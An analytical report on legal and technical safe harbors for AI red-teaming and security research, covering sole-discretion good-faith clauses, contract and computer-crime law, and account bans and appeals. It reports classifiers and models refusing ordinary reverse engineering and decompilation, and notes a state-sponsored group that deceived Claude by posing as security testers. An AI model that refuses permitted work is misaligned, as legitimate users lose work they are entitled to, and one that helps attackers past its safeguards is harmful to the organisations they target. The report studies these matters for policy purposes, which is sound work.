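The choice of decision-maker could affect a researcher who is considering whether to do the work, because it can change the researcher's expected loss. That loss is the chance that the decision-maker finds against the researcher, times the chance that the company then takes legal action, times the cost of that action to the researcher. As an invented example, suppose the chances are 10% and 20% and the cost is $100,000. The expected loss is then 0.10 × 0.20 × $100,000, or $2,000. If a neutral decision-maker would find against the same researcher only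 2% of the time, the expected loss falls to $400.

For a researcher who expects a $1,000 reward, the project is worth doing in the second case but not in the first. With these figures, the reward exceeds the expected loss only if the chance of an adverse finding is below 5%.

| Invented scenario | Chance of an adverse finding | Chance of legal action after it | Expected loss | $1,000 reward minus expected loss |
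|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company decides | 10% | 20% | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| Neutral person decides | 2% | 20% | $400 | $600 |
| Company decides, legal action is rare | 10% | 2% | $200 | $800 |
| Neutral person decides, legal action is rare | 2% | 2% | $40 | $960 |

The 20% figure is probably much too high for an AI developer. If the true figure is 2%, the project is worth doing whichever party decides, and the clause costs the researcher only $160. So the argument from expected loss is strong only if companies fairly often act on their adverse findings, or if researchers believe they do.

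The average may also understate the problem. In the first scenario the researcher has a 98% chance of losing nothing and a 2% chance of a $100,000 bill, which could end a doctoral student's career. Many people would pay much more than $2,000 to avoid that risk. Researchers also have no good way to estimate the 10%, because Anthropic does not promise to publish its decisions or its reasons. And someone who studies bias may have no reward to offset these losses beyond the value of the paper.

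### Why critics want the clause removed first

Longpre and colleagues write that "the most important condition" of a legal safe harbor is that companies should not decide good faith at their sole discretion. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of them write more cautiously that the wording "could deter good-faith security research". Neither text argues against the clause at length, but the paper's other complaints provide most of the argument.

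The most obvious complaint is conflict of interest, since independent research can embarrass the company judging it. Longpre and colleagues give the example of an artist whose tests suggested that Midjourney, an image generator, was reproducing copyrighted pictures. They report that Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account and later added penalties for that kind of research to its terms. They want companies to promise not to limit research on the grounds that it may be against the company's interests. But a company with sole discretion could always give bad faith as its reason, so it would be hard to check whether it had kept such a promise.

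Companies also have an interest in treating researchers well, because suing a respected academic would bring bad publicity and probably fewer bug reports. But this incentive protects well-known researchers more than obscure ones. In a 2024 talk, also called *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers without connections to the leading labs were afraid of losing their accounts, and perhaps their chances of working there.

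A sole-discretion clause also makes decisions hard to predict, even if the company's lawyers are fair. Longpre and colleagues report that AI researchers disagree about basic matters, such as whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release the prompts they used. Clear rules or a record of past decisions would let researchers work out what a company expects. But a company with sole discretion doesn't have to interpret its conditions the same way twice, so researchers can learn little from a lenient decision in someone else's case.

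Critics also object that the company judges researchers after the fact. This is more worrying than a court doing so, because by then the company knows how bad the finding made it look and how widely the press covered it, which could affect its view of the researcher's motives. A court could suffer from hindsight too, but the finding would not have brought it bad publicity. The timing can't be the whole problem, because Longpre and colleagues also propose judging researchers after the fact, protecting them only if they followed the rules and can "subsequently justify their actions in court".

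Whether this condition matters most depends on the kind of research. Removing Anthropic's clause would not help a researcher who studies discriminatory answers, because the promise doesn't cover that work. That researcher first needs the promise to cover more kinds of research. Ranking this condition first makes more sense for security researchers, whose work the promise already covers.

The other weakness is a concession in the paper's appendix, where Longpre and colleagues accept that definitions of good-faith research "may need to be flexible and evolve" as AI creates new risks. A company could fairly reply that discretion provides this flexibility. Longpre and colleagues also say their proposal needs more engagement with counterarguments and more empirical work on its effects.

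### How much researchers hold back

There is little evidence about AI researchers in particular. It comes mainly from informal observations by Longpre and colleagues, who say that many researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tries something. They call their sample imperfect because it leaves out people who decided against safety research altogether, so they probably missed some of the deterrence. But they were also gathering support for a safe harbor, so they may have been readier to notice fear than indifference.

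Studies of other researchers are more systematic. In *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers who had experienced legal risk in the United States or the United Kingdom, and eight professionals who support such people. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report that some had abandoned projects or avoided whole areas of research, while others carried on regardless. Some had found flaws but were afraid to report them. According to disclose.io's *Above the Parapets*, three of these people described offers of "life-changing money" for their undisclosed flaws and their silence.

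The interviewees named contract law more often than any other source of legal risk, and contract claims are the ones that an AI company can most easily give up. They also doubted that recent improvements would last, because many depend on informal decisions or non-binding guidance. Researchers have a similar reason to doubt a presumption that a company may set aside at its own discretion.

Park and Thomas looked for people who had already had legal trouble or worried about it, so their interviews can show how deterrence happens but not how common it is. In *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) tried to measure the problem with an online survey of 90 security researchers and 22 journalists. Of the researchers, 52% had received a legal threat. Of all respondents, 44% said that fear of threats had affected their work, but the survey also covered threats from criminals, so this figure doesn't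 measure fear of being sued alone. Doe and Whittaker recruited through their own websites and social media, and they warn that people who had received threats may have been more likely to answer.

The same survey suggests that threats often fail to stop people who have already finished their work. After a legal threat, 63% of those affected did not retract or change anything. Only 8% of those who reported threats of legal action against themselves or their employers said a lawsuit followed. But Pisaniello and colleagues say that threats are costly and disruptive even when their legal basis is doubtful and nobody follows them up.

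Older surveys had similar results. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues surveyed more than 100 people from mailing lists about software flaws, and almost a quarter had experienced legal threats or action. Two other researchers withdrew from the team's experiment on asking for permission because they feared retaliation from the companies. Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation* covers a 2016 survey for the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, in which six out of ten researchers worried that reporting a flaw privately would lead to legal trouble. But the agency concluded that this fear was "not a barrier per se" and thought it was more likely to change how people disclosed flaws.

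Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2023 Ars Technica article about more than 100 researchers who said they had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk would sue them. Park and Thomas interviewed several people who studied social media platforms, and *Above the Parapets* reports that legal risk in that field is getting worse as threats become more political. Platform researchers are a fairly good comparison for people who test AI, since both depend on accounts that the company controls. But a platform researcher may fear one unusually litigious owner, and AI developers have not behaved that way so far.

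Based on these studies, legal risk very likely deters some useful research, but none of them isolates the effect of a sole-discretion clause. Measuring that effect would require comparing similar researchers who faced promises with and without the clause, or counting reports before and after a company dropped it. Until someone does this, the case against the clause depends mostly on reasoning about incentives, along with good evidence that researchers notice legal risk in general.

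### The companies' reasons for keeping control

Companies have serious reasons for wanting to decide for themselves whom to trust. One is that attackers pose as testers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage, partly by telling the model that this was legitimate security work. Such deception would be easier if companies had to accept every plausible claim of good faith. A company may also know about an attacker from a confidential source, such as a government agency, that it can't reveal to the person it suspects.

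This is a strong argument for letting a company block suspicious activity immediately, but a much weaker one for giving it the final say over the safe harbor. The spies lied to the model and attacked other organisations. They did not report a flaw and ask Anthropic for protection, and no sensible reviewer would have granted it. Deciding whether to sue is also much less urgent than stopping an attack. A company can cut off access in minutes and still let someone else examine the evidence, under a duty of secrecy if necessary, before it treats the person as unprotected. The main exception is when the company needs an emergency court order, for example to stop someone from publishing customers' data, but a judge would review that request anyway.

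Companies can also argue that people can game fixed rules. If Anthropic published an exact limit on traffic, an attacker could stay just below it and copy data slowly for weeks. Someone could also follow every rule while keeping details of the flaw to sell. No list of rules can cover every trick, especially when AI models change so quickly. The concession by Longpre and colleagues about flexible definitions supports the companies' argument.

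The risk that people will game precise rules justifies adding general standards, such as "good faith" or "avoid causing any harm", but it doesn't show that the company has to be the only one applying them. Judges regularly decide whether people acted reasonably or honestly, and they can look past technical compliance when someone is plainly abusing a rule. A company that discovers a new trick can also change its conditions for future research without keeping sole discretion over work already done.

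The third reason is that the company holds most of the evidence. Its logs record the requests a researcher sent and the data that came back, and in Anthropic's case the requests should carry the tester's HackerOne username. An outside reviewer would need the company's help to interpret these records and might see customers' private information. So it makes sense for the company to establish the facts first.

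But the company's access to the logs is also a reason for someone else to check its conclusion. If only the company can see them, the researcher can't correct a mistake, such as the inclusion of traffic from another person who typed the same username. Researchers who interpret Anthropic's ban on keeping collected data strictly may also delete the records that would clear them. And the logs show little about why someone ran a test. Evidence of the motive is more likely to be in the researcher's notes, emails and study plan, which the company does not have.

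A more practical argument for sole discretion is that legal safe harbors are voluntary, so a company that loses control over who qualifies may prefer to offer no promise at all. xAI offered none when it invited reports of security flaws, and that leaves researchers worse off than Anthropic's promise does. The risk is real, particularly with smaller developers that lack large legal departments. It is probably not decisive for large companies, since OpenAI and GitHub have both made promises without reserving sole discretion over good faith. Both still decide in practice whether to sue, but they have not told researchers that the company's own opinion settles whether the research was done in good faith.

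The companies' record also counts in their favour. There seems to be no public case of an AI developer suing a researcher for testing its model in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had good reason to mention one, but the closest example they give is OpenAI's argument, in the lawsuit *The New York Times* brought against it, that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a large company, which is very different from suing a student. Disclose.io, which campaigns for researchers, says in *Security Research Threats* that dealing with a company that has a well-managed security programme "will almost never lead to legal action".

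This record makes the danger look small, and researchers should consider it before giving up a useful project. But it omits threats that ended privately and studies that people never began, and it is weak evidence of how a company would behave under new management or after a much more damaging disclosure. The record also weakens the companies' case for the clause. If Anthropic would never sue someone like the student who published on day 90, it would give up very little by letting a neutral person decide whether that student acted in good faith.

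## What the law allows a company to decide alone

A court would probably not let a company decide without any reason that research was done in bad faith, but how closely it would check the decision depends on which country's law applies. No well-known court ruling deals with a sole-discretion clause in a research safe harbor, so lawyers have to reason from cases about song rights, bank charges and a missing sailor, and they could reasonably disagree about the result.

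### Which law applies

Anthropic names no governing law in its disclosure policy or bounty rules. A judge would probably look first at the contract the researcher accepted when opening an account, because Anthropic would most likely sue for breach of that contract. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), California law governs and disputes go to courts in San Francisco. Anthropic has separate terms for UK consumers and for consumers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also choose California law, but send most disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the judge. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* distinguish personal use from business use.

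| Consumer terms | Governing law | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, most countries | California | Courts in San Francisco |
| Anthropic, UK | England | Courts in England or the user's part of the UK |
| Anthropic, EEA and Switzerland | Ireland | Irish courts, or the consumer's local courts |
| OpenAI, outside Europe | California | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days |
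| OpenAI, Europe and UK, personal use | The user's country of residence | The user's local courts |
| OpenAI, Europe and UK, business use | California | Courts in San Francisco |

Both companies have separate business terms for their APIs, which let a program send requests to a model. Researchers who run thousands of automated prompts usually need an API, so many will not have a consumer contract for that work.

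### Whether the promise binds the company

In US law a contract needs an offer, an acceptance and consideration, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's *Contracts II Outline* (2017). Consideration is what each side gives or gives up in exchange. Anthropic's statement that "we will not pursue any legal action" sounds like a commitment. In return, its conditions require researchers to report the flaw and delay publication, and the 2026 bounty rules also require them to grant Anthropic full rights to use the report. That is probably enough to count as consideration, since courts rarely ask whether an exchange was fair.

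Anthropic would have two decent replies. First, people can't accept an offer they don't know about, so someone who found the policy only after finishing the tests would struggle to argue that the tests were part of a bargain. Second, Anthropic's consumer terms state that they, and any other terms they expressly incorporate, are the entire agreement, and they don't mention the disclosure policy. A researcher could answer that Anthropic lets "supplemental terms" override the main ones, and that the disclosure rules are such terms.

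OpenAI's documents conflict more directly. OpenAI says in its terms of use that they override other agreements about its services, except service-specific terms, but it said in its 2024 bounty rules that those rules overrode other agreements. Courts usually favor the more specific document and interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it, so a researcher relying on the bounty rules probably has the better argument.

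Even without a contract, a court can enforce a promise because someone relied on it, which American lawyers call promissory estoppel. The company must have had reason to expect that people would act on its promise, someone must have done so, and it must be unjust to let the company back out. The doctrine suits a safe harbor well because the company publishes it to encourage testing. But the reliance has to be reasonable, and Anthropic warns researchers in the same sentence as its promise that it will decide who qualifies. Researchers can therefore reasonably rely on Anthropic to decide honestly, but not to decide in their favor. OpenAI and GitHub have not given that warning, so their promises are easier to rely on. In every case, the researcher should keep a record of having read the policy before starting.

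### How far California courts limit discretion

US courts read a duty of good faith and fair dealing into every contract. California's judges have had trouble reconciling this duty with clauses that give one side a free choice. In *Carma v. Marathon* (1992), the state's Supreme Court said a party must use a discretionary power in good faith, but that implied duties should not override express terms. It let a landlord end a lease to take the profit the tenant expected from subletting.

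The California Court of Appeal, in *Third Story Music, Inc. v. Waits* (1995), tried to reconcile the two principles. Third Story had sold Warner the rights to the singer Tom Waits's music from 1972 to 1983, under a contract that let Warner market the recordings or "at our election refrain". In 1993 a Third Story affiliate wanted to put four of the songs on an album. Warner had no objection of its own but insisted on Waits's approval, and Waits refused. Third Story argued that Warner had not used its discretion in good faith.

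The court ruled against Third Story, holding that judges must enforce an express discretion as written, except in the "relatively rare" case where doing so would leave the parties without the binding contract they clearly wanted. A promise that leaves a company free to do whatever it likes is illusory, meaning it binds nobody. Warner's promise about marketing looked illusory on its own, but Warner had also guaranteed Third Story a minimum payment, so the contract was binding without the court adding any duty.

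The court contrasted this with contracts in which judges had required one side to act fairly because the other side would otherwise have had no enforceable deal. One of these contracts let a bank set its own charge for bounced payments, and another let a buyer of sugar beets set the price.

A court could treat Anthropic's safe harbor either way. If "in our sole determination" means that Anthropic can withhold protection for any reason, it has promised researchers nothing on the point they care about most. A judge could then add a duty of good faith to make the agreement binding. Anthropic would reply that it gives researchers other things, such as keeping their names private and paying for useful reports, just as Warner made its guaranteed payments. Oddly, a researcher who received a bounty could then have a weaker argument than one who reported a flaw for nothing.

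Anthropic could also cite *Brandt v. Lockheed* (1984), one of the cases discussed in *Third Story*. Lockheed paid employees a fixed $600 for a patented invention and let a committee, whose decisions were "final and conclusive", grant an extra award. Two employees complained about the committee's decisions, and the court refused to intervene. Lockheed's wording is very close to Anthropic's "final and sole discretion". But Lockheed's committee was awarding a bonus on top of a guaranteed sum, whereas Anthropic is deciding whether someone gets any legal protection.

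Researchers have a better precedent in a 1997 case that the director Sondra Locke brought against Warner Bros. Locke had a deal to develop films there, and the studio could turn down projects it didn't like. LexPlug's case summary, *Locke v. Warner Bros., Inc*, states that a studio breaches its duty by refusing to consider proposals on their merits, even if it has made every payment it owes. Anthropic reserves a "determination", which sounds more like the studio's right to judge what Locke offered than Warner's right in *Third Story* to do nothing. If a court agreed, Anthropic would have to look at what the researcher did and reach a real conclusion about it.

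The law on satisfaction clauses, which make a promise depend on one party being satisfied, supports the same conclusion. Under section 228 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, courts prefer to ask, where practicable, whether a reasonable person in that party's position would be satisfied. Page's old treatise, *The Law Of Contracts*, describes a strong inclination to use this test for anything other than personal taste. For example, it is easier for a customer to honestly dislike a competent portrait than a working boiler.

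Whether a researcher acted in good faith is a question of motive, which judges regularly decide, and not a matter of taste. But the Restatement's preference only applies where the wording leaves room for it, and "in our sole determination" leaves little doubt that the company's opinion is the one that counts. The most likely result in California is therefore an honesty test, under which Anthropic would have to believe what it said about the researcher but would not have to be right. An internal email proposing to call the work bad faith because the article was embarrassing would be strong evidence against the company. Anthropic would probably not fail the test by honestly misreading its own logs.

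### Whether a company can deny permission afterwards

A researcher accused under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) can also make an argument that does not depend on the safe harbor being a contract. Kerr (2021) explains in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* that the Court reduced the question of authorization to a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which people break the law only by getting past a closed gate, such as a password prompt.

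Footnote 8 of *Van Buren* left open whether limits in "contracts or policies" can make access unauthorized under the CFAA. Kerr and Schneier on Security's *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA* (2021) both describe this as puzzling, since the Court had just cleared a man who broke a workplace policy. Kerr's best guess is that lower courts will have to separate real barriers from restrictions that only slow users down, and he would draw the line at authentication, or checking who the user is. Project DISCO suggests that contracts might bind insiders, such as employees or business partners, but not outsiders who never agreed to them. A researcher with an AI account falls between these groups, as an outsider who has accepted the company's terms.

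A company can clearly withdraw permission for future access. Schneier on Security gives the example of former employees, who are no longer authorized to use their old work systems. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a business lacked authorization when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. Whether such letters still have that effect is unsettled, according to Ohm's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*. A researcher who receives one should still stop, because being the test case would be expensive.

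A company will find it much harder to withdraw permission for past access. The act concerns the access itself, so the natural reading is that authorization depends on whether permission existed at the time. A company would do better to argue that it never gave the researcher permission, because it authorized only good-faith research and the researcher was not acting in good faith.

That argument should fail against someone who only typed prompts into a valid account. The Court rejected the government's broader reading of the act, which would have brought in limits from "a private agreement, or anywhere else", as the Congressional Research Service notes. A "sole purpose" condition is such a limit, so a later finding of bad motives should not turn ordinary prompts into hacking.

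A claim under this act could succeed against a security researcher who got past a login and reached another customer's files, because that access required the company's permission. Anthropic promises not to sue but never says that the research is authorized, so this researcher depends on the promise and on Anthropic's opinion of whether the work was done in good faith. OpenAI and GitHub treat research that follows their policies as authorized, so a court can consider a permission that existed before the test and that depends mainly on facts it can check. Researchers who study harmful or biased answers are outside Anthropic's safe harbor, but they have a better defence under this act because they don't need to get past a login. They could still face a contract claim.

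### Rational decisions in English law

English courts examine such decisions more closely. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Braganza v BP Shipping Ltd* (2015). Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of an oil tanker managed by BP, disappeared in the North Atlantic in May 2009. His contract paid a death benefit unless, "in the opinion of the Company or its insurers", the death resulted from his wilful act. A BP inquiry into safety systems listed six signs of suicide. A manager adopted its conclusion without further investigation, and BP refused to pay Braganza's widow.

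The Court ruled for the widow by three votes to two. It said that judges check for abuse where the company has a conflict of interest, especially if it is also much more powerful than the other party, but do not make the decision themselves. They ask how the company reached its decision as well as whether the result was rational. BP had failed on the first point. Suicide is inherently improbable, so the manager needed strong evidence, but he had only "straws in the wind". He had also not weighed it against signs pointing the other way, such as Braganza's normal behaviour beforehand. The dissenting judges accepted almost the same test but thought that BP had passed it.

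*Controlling contractual discretions* (Foxton, 2018) lists the duties that English courts typically imply, including to use the discretion honestly and not arbitrarily, capriciously or perversely. Anthropic's "in our sole determination" has much the same structure as BP's clause. In both, a company makes a finding about someone's state of mind and benefits if the finding is adverse. Under this test, Anthropic would have to consider its own failure to answer a report when judging a researcher who published after three months of silence, but it could still decide against the researcher.

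The *Braganza* duty has two limits in English law that would favour the company. *Braganza* was an employment case, and the Court relied partly on the trust that an employer owes its staff. Travers Smith's *Braganza 10 years on* reports a lukewarm reception in commercial disputes, and continuing uncertainty about which clauses confer a discretion and which an absolute right. The company probably has an absolute right to decide whether to sue, but deciding whether a researcher acted in good faith looks more like the fact-finding in *Braganza*. Burges Salmon's *Time to decide how to exercise contractual discretion* says that courts continue to scrutinise these clauses where power is unequal and there is a conflict of interest, and a lone researcher facing an AI developer could point to both.

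### EU consumer law and who can use it

European Union law goes further, but only for consumers. Under *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993), a standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An annex lists terms that "may be regarded as unfair", including those that give the company "the exclusive right to interpret any term of the contract" and those that bind the consumer while the company's own obligations depend on its will alone. Legal Guide's *Unfair Terms Issues* shows that Irish law, which Anthropic chose for its European consumers, also lists the exclusive right to interpret.

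Anthropic's "final and sole discretion" over whether someone has acted "in accordance with this Policy" comes close to an exclusive right to interpret it. Under the directive, an unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract survives if it can work without that term. A court could therefore strike out "in our sole determination" and leave a promise not to sue people who make a good-faith effort. A judge would then decide what counts as such an effort, which would be a better result than a researcher could expect in California or England. Choosing California law would not necessarily prevent this, because consumers keep the directive's protection if the contract has a close connection with an EU country.

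Anthropic would have reasonable objections. The annex is only indicative, so a judge would still have to find a significant imbalance. The company could say that a free promise not to sue improves the researcher's position, even with the clause attached. It could also argue that the clause defines the main subject of the bargain, which courts may not review for fairness if the wording is plain.

Many researchers can't use these arguments because they are not consumers. A consumer is a natural person acting for purposes outside their "trade, business or profession". This excludes universities and nonprofits, which are not natural persons, and people doing their jobs, such as a professor running a study, a journalist testing a chatbot for an article or a security consultant looking for bounties. A hobbyist who tests a model at home very probably qualifies. A doctoral student's status is arguable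 and may depend on whether the university employs the student to do the research.

Expertise alone does not stop someone from being a consumer. In *Costea* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a lawyer could be a consumer when borrowing money for purposes unrelated to legal practice. A security engineer who tests a chatbot out of curiosity, outside work, may therefore qualify. Anthropic's European terms are slightly broader where motives are mixed, since they cover people acting "wholly or mainly" outside their work. But Anthropic also forbids business use under those terms, so a professional who claims the terms' protection may be admitting to a breach.

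The directive's purpose only partly fits researchers. *Unfair Terms* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union's guide to its case law, explains that consumers have less bargaining power and knowledge than the business. A professional hacker may understand the system better than the company's lawyers do, but is no more likely than a hobbyist to get them to change a standard clause.

### What it costs to claim protection

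Outside EU consumer law, a researcher can realistically expect at most that the company will decide honestly and, in England, rationally. In practice, this requirement is useful as a defence if the company sues, but a claim against the company is worth little because Anthropic's general terms limit its liability to the greater of $100 and six months of the user's fees. OpenAI's limit is $100 or twelve months of fees for the service in question.

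A researcher's chance to use the safe harbor as a defence can come only after the company has asked a court to stop the work. Under Anthropic's general consumer terms, users agree in advance that breaking its rules on use would cause irreparable harm, and they give up the right to oppose a court order stopping them or to demand proof of actual damage. Those rules forbid "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures", which a lot of research involves. A judge would not have to accept all of these terms, and the safe harbor covers "any legal action", which should include a request for an order. But the researcher would have to find a lawyer quickly and persuade the judge that the safe harbor applies.

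OpenAI's arbitration is likely to be cheaper than going to court. One arbitrator hears the case, by video if possible, and OpenAI won't seek its legal fees in arbitration unless the user's claim is frivolous. But OpenAI can still go to court for an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse", which is how it would probably describe research it considers bad faith. Arbitration also creates no precedent, so other researchers would learn very little from a win.

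In an American court, each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. Anthropic's general terms require users to cover the company's losses and legal fees from an "alleged breach". California courts often interpret such clauses as covering only claims by third parties, but a researcher would have to pay a lawyer to argue this.

The hardest part is proving what the company really thought. The evidence is in its internal messages, which a researcher normally gets to see only after suing and defeating an early attempt to have the case dismissed. Third Story's case ended before that stage because the judges decided it on the contract's wording alone. Braganza's widow did get a full hearing, and she won by a single vote in the third court to consider the case, almost six years after her husband disappeared.

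## Account suspensions and verified access

A company that promises not to sue researchers can still close their accounts in seconds. For someone studying a model that runs only on the company's servers, losing the account can end the project. Companies also close accounts far more often than they sue. Anthropic (2026) reports banning millions of accounts, while no AI developer seems to have sued anyone for good-faith research. Most of those bans probably had nothing to do with research, but when a company has to judge a user's intent, it is nearly always deciding about an account.

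To address this, Longpre and colleagues proposed a second promise, a technical safe harbor, in which a company would agree not to suspend or restrict accounts because of good-faith research. They pointed out that researchers use the same accounts for other work, so a suspension over one risky test can stop several projects. OpenAI and Anthropic make no such exception in their current guidance on warnings and bans.

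### From a flagged request to a closed account

The first judgement usually comes from a classifier, a program that sorts requests by how dangerous they look. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the consequence of being flagged is fairly mild. If a classifier flags a request to Opus 5.5 as a cybersecurity matter, the tool reruns it on an older model, Opus 4.8, and the session stays on that model until the user switches back (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*). Anthropic tells users to expect this in security work and says it is "not an account flag".

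OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, its guidance for an earlier version of the coding tool Codex, describes a similar system that sent suspicious requests to a less capable model. But OpenAI applied some of these checks to whole accounts, and users who lost access to the more capable model could get it back by verifying their identity. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead "in most cases".

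Switching models is less severe than a ban, but it can spoil an experiment. Someone measuring how Opus 5.5 responds to requests for malware could end up with answers from Opus 4.8. OpenAI's API logs showed which model had replied, so a careful researcher could catch the problem there. Missing answers are harder to explain. Longpre and colleagues noted that outsiders often can't tell whether a filter caught the prompt, the model declined it, or the interface cut off the reply.

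OpenAI can warn users for "attempts to bypass safety filters, content restrictions, or other safeguards", a description that also fits red teaming, and can close their accounts if the violations continue. Anthropic bans people for repeated violations of its usage policy, among other reasons. It warns API customers when violations across their account pass certain thresholds, so a university lab that shares one account could get a warning because of one student's experiment.

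All of this can happen before anyone at the company asks what the work is for. Cornelißen observes that Anthropic's usage policy leaves room for security research on systems the user owns, but a classifier can't determine ownership from the task alone.

### What users learn about a decision

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | In the notice to the user | A general list of causes; its Safeguards team can look into the individual case |
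| Who hears an appeal | Not stated | The Safeguards team |
| What can be appealed | Warnings, suspensions and closures | Bans, by form; warnings, by email |
| Deadline for an answer | None | None; replies are slower than usual |
| Regular figures on appeals | Apparently none | Every six months |

Anthropic's Safeguards team reviews appeals and also designs and runs the systems that detect violations, so it is checking its own work. People who lose their accounts can still log in to export their data, but Anthropic may restrict what they receive, depending on the violation. Losing access to transcripts could hurt a researcher's appeal, because they are the best evidence of what the test involved.

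OpenAI's notices may explain little. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes using Codex to build a tool that exported account records from the developer's own software service. About a day later, the developer received an automated warning for "Cyber Abuse". The developer appealed and explained the project, but OpenAI upheld the warning without saying which prompt or rule was involved or what to avoid in future.

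This is one developer's account and may be incomplete. But OpenAI replied in the thread and did not dispute that the explanation was missing. It called the request for clearer information "useful feedback" and said it had no timeline to share. A researcher who gets an answer like this can't work out what to change or whether the reviewer understood the project.

The 2024 survey scored Anthropic as offering no appeals, so the form is an improvement. That survey still seems to be the latest systematic comparison of appeals at Google, Meta and Midjourney.

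### How often appeals succeed

Users won about 4% of their appeals against account suspensions in late 2024, according to Anthropic (2025). The share was about 3% in both halves of 2025, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2025 and January 2026. It rose to nearly 11% in the first half of 2026.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
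|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The last column is not an error rate, because there were only about 35 appeals for every thousand bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how many of the other bans were mistakes. The true error rate could be well below 1% if the people who didn't appeal were mostly fraudsters with thousands of throwaway accounts, or much higher if many were honest users who gave up. The figures also count only the mistakes that Anthropic acknowledged.

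It is unclear why the success rate tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as bans rose almost eightfold, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. It may also have changed what it counts. In August 2025 it described only enforcement of its usage policy, but by January 2026 it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves.

None of these figures show how researchers fared, because Anthropic doesn't separate bans by reason or by type of user. Anthropic's separate *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of the Claude app. OpenAI doesn't appear to publish a reversal rate for account bans, and no developer appears to publish one for researchers. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often companies wrongly suspend people for good-faith research.

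### Midjourney and the early suspensions

The best-known early case is Reid Southen, an artist whose account Midjourney repeatedly suspended. Longpre and colleagues, who included Southen, cited an article he had written with Gary Marcus as their source for the unexplained suspensions of researchers.

The published evidence from that period depends heavily on one affected person, Southen, who is a good witness to the loss of access but is in a weaker position to say why Midjourney acted. Southen was testing the AI system itself, which is the kind of work a safe harbor for AI research is meant to protect, while most of the people at the centre of the 2026 cases were not.

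### The reverse-engineering bans of autumn 2026

Reverse engineering means taking a product apart, in these cases mostly its software, to work out how it functions. In autumn 2026, a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything made this easy with Claude Code and Codex. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, describes people who put new operating systems on their smart TVs, turned baby monitors into AI assistants and revived gadgets their manufacturers had abandoned.

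By early November many of them had run into restrictions. Several Claude users reported that the model refused to decompile software, which means turning a finished program back into code a person can read. A Codex user who posts as log4j and had worked on Samsung TVs reported a ban for violating OpenAI's rules on "cyber abuse". Cornelißen quotes log4j as saying they had done "only local reverse engineering" and had never used OpenAI to exploit a flaw. Other Codex users reported warnings or restricted accounts, some after asking for help with their own code.

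All of this comes from the users themselves, mostly in social media posts. OpenAI holds the logs that would show whether they described their work accurately. It is unclear how many people lost accounts, or for how long.

The best confirmation that OpenAI restricted accounts over this work is an October 26 reply on X by Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer. He wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that "there is no prohibition against reverse engineering with codex", and that a fix was on the way. But this was a post by one employee, and Cornelißen found no official statement or change of policy. Two weeks after the post, Koebler still described the restrictions as a current problem. Neither writer reports that OpenAI restored anyone's account, so it isn't known which restrictions, if any, the company reversed.

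Koebler argues that the restrictions show big AI companies protecting other big companies from their customers, but the evidence for this is weak. Users of Claude Code also complained of false alarms over an old video game and a driver for a user's own 3D printer, and the developer on OpenAI's forum was exporting data from a private business. An oversensitive classifier would explain all of these cases. It would also fit Gogineni's statement, although the word "mostly" in that statement leaves room for some deliberate blocks.

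A false alarm in Claude Code typically left the user with an older model, while users could lose their whole account over one in OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI could reduce that harm by limiting what happens after an uncertain flag, even if it got no better at judging good faith.

A legal safe harbor would not have helped these users, because they were using AI to study televisions and printers, and most safe harbors cover research on the AI company's own systems. OpenAI can't authorize anyone to take apart Samsung's software. It could only promise not to close the account of anyone who does so lawfully. Koebler reports that some of these users were moving to models they could run on their own machines, which isn't an option for someone studying ChatGPT itself.

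### Who can get verified access

OpenAI and Anthropic both let people who do security work apply for looser restrictions in advance. OpenAI called its programme Trusted Access for Cyber and now mostly uses the name Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main proof | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | For individuals: an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models |
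| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and enterprises | Stronger verification and separate approval | Specialised security models, for work such as penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Government photo ID or business verification; a description of the work | Tasks such as malware analysis and checking reported flaws |
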